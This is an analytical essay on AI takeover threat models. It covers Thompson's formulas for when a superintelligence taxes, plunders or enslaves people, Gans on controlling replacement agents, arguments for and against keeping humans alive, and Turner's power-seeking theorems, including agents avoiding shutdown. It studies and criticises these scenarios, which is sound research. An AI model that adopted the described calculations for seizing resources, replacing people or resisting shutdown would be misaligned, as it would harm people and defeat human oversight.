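Communication makes threats and ownership possible as well as trade. If ants understood us, we could threaten to poison them unless they left, and if they believed us, we would not have to pay for food to trade with them or for the poison. People can already communicate with dogs to some extent, and they mostly own dogs and breed them to be obedient. A dog that stars in films may earn its trainer a fortune and be rewarded with biscuits.

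### Thompson's model of taxing and plundering

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes that a superintelligence would take whatever it profitably could. He imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He works out what it would do in four cases, depending on what people can do about a theft.

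In the first case, people can punish the superintelligence, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The best outcome for the superintelligence is to steal without being punished, the next best is to buy, and the worst is to steal and be punished. It moves first, so it has to predict whether people would punish a theft, which they will do if punishing it would be less bad for them than tolerating it. The superintelligence buys the zinc at the market price if it expects punishment and steals it otherwise. Thompson accepts that some thefts would go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would be too expensive.

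In the second case, no government can punish a superintelligence, but several superintelligences of equal strength control different areas. People can move from one area to another and take their ability to produce zinc with them. The local superintelligence now has a reason to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. It won't trade, because it gets more by skimming.

In the third case, there is a single dominant superintelligence and people have nowhere to flee. If it takes everything they have, they have no reason to produce much zinc next year, so it may prefer to tax them and leave them just enough to keep them working. Thompson bases this on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure ruler doesn't take everything because it benefits from the output of the whole territory.

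Whether taxing beats plundering depends on patience. Let S be what plunder yields in the first period, s what the superintelligence gets in each later period from people it has plundered, and T what it gets each period by taxing. Thompson assumes that S is greater than T and T is greater than s. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the superintelligence values the next period relative to this one. Taxing forever is worth

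T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and plundering is worth S now and s in every period after that, which comes to

S + δs/(1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. Then δ has to be at least 6/9, or about 0.67, for taxing to pay at least as well as plundering. With δ = 0.8, taxing is worth 20 and plundering 14, so the superintelligence taxes. With δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and plundering 11, so it plunders. The same formula applies to the second case if T is what the superintelligence gets by skimming and s is what it gets after people have fled.

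In the fourth case, the superintelligence has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many others are about to claim the same zinc, so it has no future taxes to protect. But it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, and people can refuse to make more than they need to live on. It can then steal the little they make, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. If an ordinary purchase is worth E to it and ignoring people is worth I, it pays in advance when its discount factor over the delay is at least I/E, which is 0.6 if E = 5 and I = 3. Thompson based this case on Peter Leeson's earlier work on trade with bandits in west central Africa.

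| Case | Condition for the better outcome | What people get | What they get otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can punish theft | Punishing costs them less than the theft | The market price for their zinc | Nothing for the stolen zinc |
| Several rival superintelligences | The local one is patient enough | They lose part of their zinc each period | One plunder, then a lighter loss each period under a rival |
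| One dominant superintelligence | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | They keep enough zinc to go on producing | Plunder every period |
| A single encounter | Discount factor at least I/E | Payment in advance | Bare subsistence, with nobody bothering them |

Thompson's claim that people's position gets worse from each case to the next is doubtful for the last two. By his own ranking of payoffs, people who get payment in advance do as well as they can, while taxpayers under a dominant ruler lose something every period and get nothing back. In this model, people may therefore be better off facing a robber who will soon leave than a ruler who will stay.

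Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is impatient, all at once. But the outcomes he counts as better than the worst include enslavement. He treats it as a form of the third case, in which the superintelligence is "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat". It would feed, treat and educate its slaves as far as this raised their output. The model gives a patient owner a reason to avoid cruelty that lowers output, but no reason to avoid cruelty that raises it.

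Under the formula, taxation beats plunder most easily when the tax is as heavy as people can bear. If the superintelligence can raise T from 4 to 7 without reducing production, the patience it needs falls from 0.67 to 0.33. But Thompson mentions that a ruler that could credibly limit its own share might get people to invest more and end up with more itself.

### Whether people would stay worth taxing

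The third case depends most on the assumption that s is smaller than T, meaning that once the superintelligence has taken everything, it gets less in each later period than it would have got by taxing. This is reasonable if only people can make zinc. But suppose the superintelligence can remove them and run the mines itself, earning 5 per period after expenses, compared with 4 from taxes. Plunder then yields more in the first period and in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, plundering is worth 55 and taxing 40. With 0.99, they are worth 505 and 400. Greater patience, which protected people in the original model, here raises the advantage of plundering from 15 to 105.

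Thompson addresses this in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence were better at making zinc, its computing power might be more useful for designing nanomachines or working on interstellar engineering, so it would leave the zinc to people. This is the same argument as Armstrong's example of trade in videos and hamburgers, and it has the same weakness. It explains why a superintelligence would want the labour of people who have the land, food and energy they need to live, but not why it would let them have those resources instead of using them to run more machines.

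*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with ordinary labour markets and no theft, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Some work may remain for people, but wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. For the same reason, no video-maker in Armstrong's example can earn more than four hamburgers per video.

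Restrepo does not think people must end up poorer. He expects computing power to go first to work that is critical for future progress, such as fusion energy, which could leave large parts of the labour market unchanged (Fortune, 2026). Average wages would be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. This is the best support for Thompson's footnote, but it rests on a strong assumption, because people also need land and energy, and a growing machine economy would compete for both.

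Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages, but earlier machines took over only particular tasks. A technology that could replace people in every task, including any new ones, might push wages below what a person needs to stay alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses. Some still have jobs, mostly in entertainment, but most were no longer needed after the car. Comparative advantage guarantees that some exchange would benefit both sides, but it puts no lower limit on the price of labour.

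It does not even guarantee that people will do the tasks at which they have the advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and looks for the cheapest way to divide them between a person and an AI. However large the person's advantage at one step, it can still be cheapest to give that step to the AI, because the cheapest division also depends on the steps before and after. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the areas where people still have an advantage, such as checking what AI systems have done, as precarious. Thompson's tax base might therefore exist for a while and then disappear, and a patient superintelligence would plan for that, although none of this shows that human work will soon be worthless.

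His other assumptions are more plausible in some situations than in others. Competition between superintelligences protects people only if people can move from one ruler to another and the rulers don't agree on a common tax rate. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But δ also has to reflect the chance that the arrangement will end. A superintelligence that expected a rival to seize its mines next year would give little weight to next year's taxes, even if it expected to live for a billion years.

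The fourth case assumes that the superintelligence must choose between paying people, robbing them and ignoring them. It could also threaten to kill them unless they produced more, as slave-owners did. And once it has paid people and they have produced the zinc, something has to stop it from taking the zinc and taking back the payment. This is an example of the general problem of keeping agreements between unequal parties.

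Thompson also considers a self-sufficient superintelligence that wants nothing people own but pollutes their environment. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to offer more if the harm were greater. But if it is self-sufficient, it is hard to see what they could offer that it would want.

### Evidence from other species

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez bases his optimism on biology. When animals with different goals live in the same place, he argues, the stronger seldom wipe out or rule the weaker. Often the two benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could do terrible harm to bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. In other cases the two sides avoid each other, as when a diver who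 meets jellyfish swims somewhere else. Most often the stronger species ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

Brennan-Marquez also asks why greater ability should change this, since it makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as elimination. Suppose people invented a way of killing whole schools of jellyfish at once. They might use it, but the same technology might let a diver deal with just the one jellyfish in the way, which would be less trouble than killing them all. Similarly, an AI that needed energy could seize the power stations, or it could invent a better source and leave them alone. Fighting also tends to get harder as it goes on, because desperate opponents adapt and retaliate. Without some further reason to expect otherwise, Brennan-Marquez thinks the old pattern would continue.

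The last step of this argument is the weakest. Greater ability may make every option easier, but not equally, and it also reduces what the weaker side has to offer. Bees are safe partly because we have no better way to pollinate crops, and jellyfish partly because they don't have anything we want. People, unlike jellyfish, occupy land and use energy that a power-seeking AI might want, and they could build a rival AI.

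Counting relationships between species is also misleading. Nearly all of the many kinds of plankton would count as cases of harmless indifference, but they are a poor guide to what happens to animals that live where people want to build farms. Brennan-Marquez himself notes that human indifference has badly damaged many rainforest species. A count of today's relationships also leaves out extinct species. Hall, who is otherwise an optimist, points out that our nearest relatives were exterminated as our species spread across the globe. They lived much as we did and wanted the same things, so they may be a better comparison for humanity than plankton.

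Human conquest fits neither side's prediction very well. Thompson begins with Viking raids and with feudal lords who took tribute from their serfs, and the Spanish in America put many of the people they conquered to forced labour. The victors often kept the defeated alive because they needed workers. This supports Thompson's claim that a ruler with an interest in future output avoids destroying its subjects, but it offers little evidence that a conqueror would choose voluntary trade. A conqueror that needs no workers also has much less reason to spare the people it defeats.

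Brennan-Marquez, like Thompson, counts some bleak outcomes as acceptable. He suggests that an AI might "farm" people, and that this need not be a catastrophe, since domestic cats no longer have to spend their days looking for food. Beekeeping, though, has increased the number of bees while giving them no say in how they are treated. Beekeepers breed them selectively, transport them, replace their honey with syrup, and destroy sick hives.

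### Seeking power within the law

Barnett has also argued that wanting power is no reason to seek it unlawfully. People want money and influence too, and most get what they can by working, trading and compromising. He sees law as a compromise that lets agents with conflicting goals pursue them without constantly fighting. If people obeyed the law because they shared the same goals, he argues, they would hardly need criminal law. AI systems with goals of their own could join this compromise, and he doesn't think greater intelligence would necessarily break it. If genetically engineered people became smarter with each generation, some of them would become judges and police officers, and the legal system would get better at dealing with clever criminals. AI systems could strengthen it in the same way.

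This is a good objection to assuming that an AI that wants resources will steal them. It is strongest if AI systems improve gradually, many of them have similar abilities, and they come to depend on the same courts and contracts as everyone else. It is much weaker for an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, because the law restrains an agent only if someone can enforce it. Thompson's first case depends on the same condition, since people there get the market price as long as they can punish a theft and have reason to do so.

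Even if AI systems obeyed the law, some people would be unable to support themselves. Barnett himself thinks wages could fall below subsistence, which could happen without anyone breaking a law. Owners of land or energy could live by selling or renting it to AI systems for as long as the law protected their property. People with only their labour to sell would be like Armstrong's video-maker, who uses 10,000 joules to earn at most four hamburgers. They would depend on support from the owners, the state or the AI systems.

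## The argument that other minds are worth more than raw materials

Most resources serve an agent's goals only once somebody has worked out how to use them. Copper, for example, is little use to an agent that doesn't know how to smelt it. Some people conclude that other minds, which can work out such uses, are among the most valuable things a capable agent could find, and that it would lose by destroying them, much as someone would lose by burning a laptop for warmth. If they are right, people have something to offer a powerful AI besides ordinary labour, and the AI would have reason to keep them alive even if it didn't care about them.

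The argument has four steps:

1. An agent reaches its goals by turning matter and energy into what it wants, and doing this well takes intelligence.
2. Intelligence is much scarcer than matter and energy.
3. Other agents already have intelligence, which would be lost if they were destroyed.
4. A capable agent therefore gains more by keeping, recruiting or controlling other minds than by using the matter in their bodies.

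### Early statements

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an article published in the newspaper *The Press* on June 13, 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might keep people as people keep useful animals. He expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and thought that people would probably be better off domesticated than in their present wild state.

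*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) addresses an AI that might be deciding whether to exterminate humanity. It argues that people would be worth more to the AI alive than their atoms would be, whatever its final goal.

Elon Musk has made a simpler version of this argument part of the plan for his company xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he thinks "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" to a superintelligence, and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. Musk's version depends on the AI being curious about the universe, while the four steps are supposed to work even for an AI that wants only paperclips.

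### Intelligence in general and the minds that already exist

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the assumption that general intelligence is always valuable. It separates three questions: whether intelligence helps a species survive, whether it is useful for other ends, and whether it has moral worth. The argument here concerns only usefulness, which depends on the situation. A brilliant lawyer is no help to an agent that needs a tunnel dug. More importantly, a mind uses matter for its own goals. An engineer who works for a rival may turn copper into weapons, and greater skill makes her more dangerous to the agent. Another mind is useful to an agent only if the agent can pay, persuade or force it to work towards the agent's goals, or can change what it wants.

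Intelligence is scarcer than matter in the solar system today, but an AI that can copy itself can turn computers and energy into more minds. For such an AI, intelligence is only as scarce as computers and energy. The more it values an extra mind, the more reason it has to take the land and power stations that people are using and run one itself.

The value of another mind also depends on how many the agent already has. All the world's intelligence together is enormously valuable, but an agent deciding whether to keep one more mind needs to know only what that mind would add. Suppose a plan contains 1,000 mistakes, and each reviewer finds a tenth of those that remain. The first reviewer finds 100. After fifty reviewers, about five mistakes are left, so the fifty-first would find about half a mistake on average. An AI that already runs billions of minds would gain almost nothing from another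 one like them.

Now suppose the fifty reviewers are copies of one mind and all find the same 100 mistakes. That leaves 900, and a reviewer who thinks differently may find 90 of them. So if people are worth keeping as advisers, it will be because they think differently from AI systems, not because they think well. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) similarly concludes that a dramatically more intelligent AI would not see human reasoning as our unique asset, though there might be something special about human experience. It isn't obvious, however, how human experience would be useful to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

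Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even differences in how people think would protect them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that a superintelligence could design AI minds that were far more diverse than people and used less energy. They also point out that a person paired with a chess program now does worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI often do worse at diagnosis than the AI alone. The chess example is weak evidence about an AI that needs facts only people have, because a chess program already has complete information about the position.

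In a February 2026 interview with Musk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that people aren't as interesting as what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would get an AI only a minuscule increase in the number of identical robots, while it would lose the information in humanity and never see how people might develop. Patel's comparison is still the right one, because an agent deciding what to do with some matter has to consider its best use, which may not be making a few more identical robots.

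### Minds as protection against surprises

An AI that wants only paperclips still has reason to fill its territory with minds. A heap of paperclips can't defend itself, and the AI can't foresee every natural disaster or attack, so it needs something nearby that can recognise a new danger and work out what to do. One central mind couldn't do this over large distances because signals would take too long. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, so a guard there who asked for instructions would wait more than eight years for an answer. Trading firms pay to put their computers close to stock exchanges for a similar reason, though they are avoiding delays of only tiny fractions of a second.

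The AI would therefore station minds wherever it had something to protect, and let them make their own decisions. These minds would probably come to differ, because a mind specialised for local conditions can use fewer resources than one prepared for any conditions.

This is a good reason to expect many minds in the AI's territory, but not to expect any of them to be human. The AI can build its own guards, and it would want them to share its goal, since a guard that wanted something else might keep the metal. Existing minds have an advantage mainly where the AI has just arrived, because they are already there and know the place, while its own guards may be years away. Similarly, an empire that rules through local chiefs depends on them until it can send its own governors.

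The argument also doesn't imply that the guards would have good lives. They could decide how to protect the paperclips, but not whether to. If constant anxiety made them more watchful, the AI would have a reason to make them anxious.

### Humanity as a source of information

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* tries to explain why an AI would keep people in particular. The essay treats learning as a form of compression. Someone who knows that planets move in ellipses can replace thousands of observations with a few numbers and predict where the planets will be next year. An agent that compresses its observations better has more accurate beliefs and can achieve more, so it has reason to look for new patterns whatever its goal.

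According to the essay, an AI can't find such patterns by running simulations, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the AI already knows. It needs complexity from outside, and life on Earth and human civilisation are the largest known source. A paperclip-making AI might one day have to compete with a screwdriver-making AI, and some pattern in human life could help it win. So once people were no threat, it would keep them alive and interfere as little as possible, to avoid spoiling the data.

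The claim about simulations is too strong. Chess programs have become far better than any person by playing against themselves, given only the rules. An AI can know the laws that govern something and still learn a great deal about their consequences. But no simulation can recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as the words of a song that only one village knows. This is a better reason to keep people alive, though it may only justify keeping them until they have been interviewed.

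An AI that valued complexity alone would not favour people. Scott Alexander points out in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that random noise is more complex than humans by some formal definitions, so an AI that valued that kind of complexity might replace people with noise. The essay partly avoids this problem because it is about complexity that an AI can compress, and noise has no patterns to find.

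A commenter on the essay asked how likely it was that a flourishing society of happy people would be the best possible arrangement of matter for producing novelty. An AI might learn more from people it forced to be creative, from a genetically engineered species, or from a carefully designed chaotic machine. The reply was that interference would contaminate the data, much as a language model's output contaminates the next model's training data. This is a good reason not to disturb people if the AI wants to know what undisturbed people do, but it doesn't explain why a paperclip-making AI would want to know that more than anything else it could study.

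The essay's evidence comes from human behaviour, such as protecting some isolated islanders from contact and sterilising Mars probes. But many people care about the islanders for their own sake, and the argument was supposed to work without relying on that kind of concern.

### Turchin's case for keeping people

In the 2021 version of *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin gives a longer list of uses for people. An AI might want to simulate human history to estimate how often civilisations build AI systems, and what sort of alien AI it could meet in space. This would be harder if it had killed everyone early on. Each person also holds a lot of unique information that might be impossible to reconstruct. The AI could trade people, or information about them, to an alien AI or a benevolent one. It might also find other uses for people later.

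This last use matters because an AI that keeps people alive can still kill them later, but it can't bring them back once they are extinct. Suppose killing everyone would gain an AI 1 unit, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that people will turn out to be worth 5,000 units. Keeping them is then worth 5 units on average, so the AI should wait as long as their upkeep takes less than 4.

Turchin tries to show that an AI would need very little material to keep humans alive. He allows 10 tons for each person in a space habitat, or about 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much, and he assumes it makes up half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so the habitats would use less than one part in 100 billion. He calls this the price of human atoms, but it is the amount of material needed to house people in space. Keeping the whole Earth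 for them would take up far more, and Turchin grants that an AI in a hurry would give up the most by choosing this option. He recommends it anyway, partly because the Earth may hold information found nowhere else.

Turchin then adds up the benefits of keeping people and subtracts the drawbacks. The benefits include people's usefulness and the possibility that someone is testing the AI in a simulation to see how it treats people. The drawbacks are the risk that people pose and the value the AI forgoes by not using their atoms and habitat. People survive only as long as the total stays above zero. Turchin argues that it always will, because their atoms matter less as the AI gains resources. But he expects people's usefulness to shrink too, and he doesn't show that it would shrink more slowly. His estimate that people are worth at least 1% of the resources available to an AI is a guess.

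A reader of Turchin's 2017 version objected that an AI would discount arguments from someone who obviously wants to live. That isn't a serious problem, because the AI could check the arguments itself, although it would have to supply the missing figures. Turchin gives his message only about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

### Replacement

Even if a mind is worth far more than raw matter, an agent might be able to replace it, removing it and using its resources to run another mind that serves the agent's goals better. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, raise this possibility against the argument from comparative advantage. They point out that an AI that could gain by trading with people might gain more by eliminating them, creating "a better trading partner", and trading with that instead.

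Suppose that keeping the existing agents yields 4 units per period. Replacing them yields 5 per period, but there is a one-time cost of 20 for winning the fight and building the substitutes. If δ is the discount factor, keeping them is worth

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ),

and replacing them is worth 5/(1 − δ) − 20. Replacement therefore pays when

(5 − 4)/(1 − δ) > 20,

which means that δ has to be above 0.95.

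| Discount factor | Value of keeping the agents | Value of replacing them | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | Keep |
| 0.95 | 80 | 80 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 400 | 480 | Replace |

A patient agent is more dangerous to people here than an impatient one, because the gain from replacing them is small but lasts forever. In Thompson's model of taxation, by contrast, patience makes the agent less dangerous.

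An impatient ruler may also change its mind. With δ = 0.9, an extra unit in every period is worth 10 in total, so replacing the existing agents becomes worthwhile once the ruler has to give up less than 10 to do it. This could happen because the ruler gets better at building substitutes, or because it has learned what only the existing agents knew. If losing that knowledge was part of what the ruler would have given up, recording it first reduces the loss, and the information no longer protects people as Turchin hoped it would.

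Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's horses, whose numbers fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. The wage that would have kept them all in work was too low to pay for their feed.

### Whether an AI could control its replacements

Anyone who makes a new agent has to keep it under control. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) argues that this problem could stop a paperclip-making AI from seizing power. He starts with a "jungle" economy in which every person has a strength between 0 and 1. An agent can take everything from anyone weaker without effort, and nobody can form alliances. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than everyone and always has a use for more resources will take everything.

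Gans then supposes that the AI has to use up resources to become strong. Let f(s) be the resources held by people of strength s, and c(y) what the AI uses up to reach strength y. It chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y),

which is what it takes from everyone weaker minus what it has used up. If the next person's resources are always worth more than the extra strength needed to take them, the AI goes all the way to y = 1. Suppose people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly. If reaching strength y uses up 40y² units, the AI takes everything and has 60 left. If it uses up 100y², the AI does best to stop at y = 1/2, where it has taken 50 units and used up 25.

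So far nothing prevents the AI from becoming stronger if that serves its goal. But Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It switches on research AIs, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. They won't switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason. The paperclip AI therefore stays weak and has to get its resources through voluntary trade.

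One objection is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist the goal of collecting resources for it and then stopping. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure its job was done, and because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gaining power in case it was needed again. He admits he can't answer another objection, that a single AI might improve itself while keeping its original goal. Then there would be no separate specialist to fear, and the AI would take whatever it profitably could. Thompson goes further and assumes that his superintelligence can control any agents it creates.

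An agent that makes mistakes may find it hard to keep the same goal through many changes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) is a theoretical analysis of agents that can rewrite themselves. It concludes that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment deteriorate exponentially, though incomplete knowledge alone does not. If each rewrite preserved 99% of the original aim, for instance, a hundred rewrites would preserve only about 37%. A careful agent might therefore prefer not to rewrite itself.

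Gans's result helps people most while the AI is still weak, and doesn't help them against an AI that already has power, perhaps because a government gave it weapons. Such an AI could replace miners with digging machines, which wouldn't threaten it the way a research AI might. People would be safer only in jobs where a good substitute would have to be capable enough to threaten its maker.

Even there, the risk would have to be fairly large. In the replacement example with δ = 0.99, if the substitutes have a chance q of escaping control and leaving the ruler with nothing from them, replacement is worth 500(1 − q) − 20. This is less than the 400 from keeping the existing subjects only if q is above 0.16. With a 10% risk, replacement is worth 430, so the ruler still replaces its subjects. This assumes that the existing agents are safe, but people can rebel or build new AI systems. A ruler would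 prefer to keep them if they were weaker, more predictable and easier to watch than anything it could build, and it would then have a reason to keep them weak.

### Keeping minds without leaving them free

Being valuable to others does not necessarily make something safer. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* notes that people value sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns. Alexander objects similarly to Musk's plan: many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might keep people in tanks, or make half of them suffer to compare them with the other half. It might also lose interest. Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very happy rats, but once they had seen what happened, they went back to other experiments, such as seeing how long rats struggle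 before they drown.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and learn mostly from crude simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

How much of humanity an AI would need to keep depends on what it wanted from people:

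| What the AI wants | What it has to keep | What it can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Enough people to do the work | Their freedom |
| A different way of thinking | Some people, or running copies of their minds | Most people |
| Facts about people and their history | Records and scans | Anyone alive |
| A possible future use | Frozen brains or detailed scans | Anyone alive in the meantime |
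| Data on an undisturbed society | A whole society, left to itself | Any concern for how it fares |

Turchin's own figures show how strongly an AI might prefer records to living people. A space base for a small group of people would weigh up to several thousand tons, while information about humanity would fit into a few milligrams of computing material. He asks an AI that must kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or scanning them, so that it could bring them back later. Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive as a running copy, but a scan that nobody runs doesn't keep anyone alive.

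Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control either. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume anyone could control AI systems with a million times humanity's intelligence. He hopes for an AI that lets people grow and prosper because it wants to see what they do next.

Of the uses in the table, only gathering data on an undisturbed society gives an AI a reason to leave people alone, and it would also give the AI a reason not to help them. If a plague broke out, an AI that could easily cure it would learn more about undisturbed people by watching than by intervening.

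## How much the prediction depends on the agent's goals

An AI's treatment of people, including whether it would keep them alive, depends on what it wants from them. Its goals may also determine whether it would seek power over them at all. A painter might benefit from a fortune but still not give up painting to earn one. Some philosophers think that we likewise can't reliably infer that an artificial agent will pursue power just because power would help it. If they are right, we can learn little from Bostrom's thesis about how such agents would treat others.

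A common reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with much less effort than a person could. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects the drawbacks to be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. An AI that loves calculating digits of pi might hate to stop for even an hour to seek power. Gallow is right about dislikes, but time and energy are useful for nearly every goal, and a more capable agent may need less of both to get the same amount of power.

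In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. He gives himself as an example. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

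### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model in which the world is a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function represents the agent's final goal by assigning a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted by δ.

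They measure power as average success across many goals. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and V(s) the highest discounted total the agent can get starting from s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − δ)/δ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can no longer affect. The factor (1 − δ)/δ turns a total into an average per period.

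Suppose a robot stands at a fork. It can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a workshop and settle permanently at one of two benches:

```
fork ──── off
  └────── workshop ──── bench A
              └──────── bench B
```

In this example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the same reward R in every period, so V − R = R/(1 − δ) − R = δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying by (1 − δ)/δ leaves R, which averages 1/2. In the workshop the robot can pick the better of two benches, and the higher of two rewards averages 2/3, so the robot has more power there than when it is off. With nine benches the average would be 9/10.

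The main theorem is about which choices are optimal. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to "off", bench A and bench B. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and a bench gets it in the other four. If the robot is so patient that only its final position matters, entering the workshop is optimal in those four cases.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent's other options don't overlap with either set. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In this sense, "most" goals make seeking power optimal. For example, if turning left in the video game Pac-Man means running into a ghost, most reward functions favour another direction, because the player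 can still reach thousands of outcomes by staying alive. This is true even though most of those reward functions are unrelated to the game's real score.

The tendency depends on the agent's patience. An impatient robot, with δ close to 0, compares only being off with standing inside the workshop door, and each is better for half of the reward functions. Even for a patient agent, the option with more power isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives an agent more power than going north-east (3/4 versus 2/3) because it keeps an extra final state within reach. But going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions, because for those goals going north would be a detour.

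The robot at the fork is the only agent in its environment, and the theorem holds without any others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't formally understand whether, when or why seeking power would disempower others.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the theorems to many agents that don't choose optimally, and finds that a greater proportion of goals lead to power-seeking as the power at stake grows. He also predicts that AI systems with badly specified goals would take resources from people because resources are limited. This argument from scarcity is reasonable, but it is informal and doesn't follow from the theorems.

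### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad objects that showing an AI would avoid shutdown doesn't show that it would try to take over. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over. But an agent might keep its options open for some other purpose, such as saving the whales.

He also doubts that one can predict behaviour by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of the workshop, so most reward functions now favour going there. Anyone who trusts the count should conclude that Dreamland would make AI systems safe. Alternatively, one could say that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and treat Dreamland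 as a single "off" state, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent will do.

The alternative is more plausible. An agent that wants paperclips would stay out of Dreamland, however many states it has, because there are no paperclips in it. The agent would also avoid being switched off for the same reason. The objection therefore weakens the counting argument more than it weakens Omohundro's older argument that a robot can't play chess if it is switched off.

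Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. A robot that assigns a value of 3 to "off" and less to each bench will switch itself off. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to have had one of them. Training might similarly make some goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

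The risk therefore depends on how far training would have to miss its target to produce a dangerous AI. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that it outweighed their loss.

Thorstad doubts that errors would be this large. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument by saying that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. A model that understands morality should be easier to train to behave well, but its answer to a question doesn't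 show that the training has worked.

### Gallow's three weak biases

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent. The number has the same average for every world, is as likely to be high as low, and is independent of the numbers for other worlds. The desires can be about how things happen as well as how they end. For example, an AI working on pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to repurpose people's atoms.

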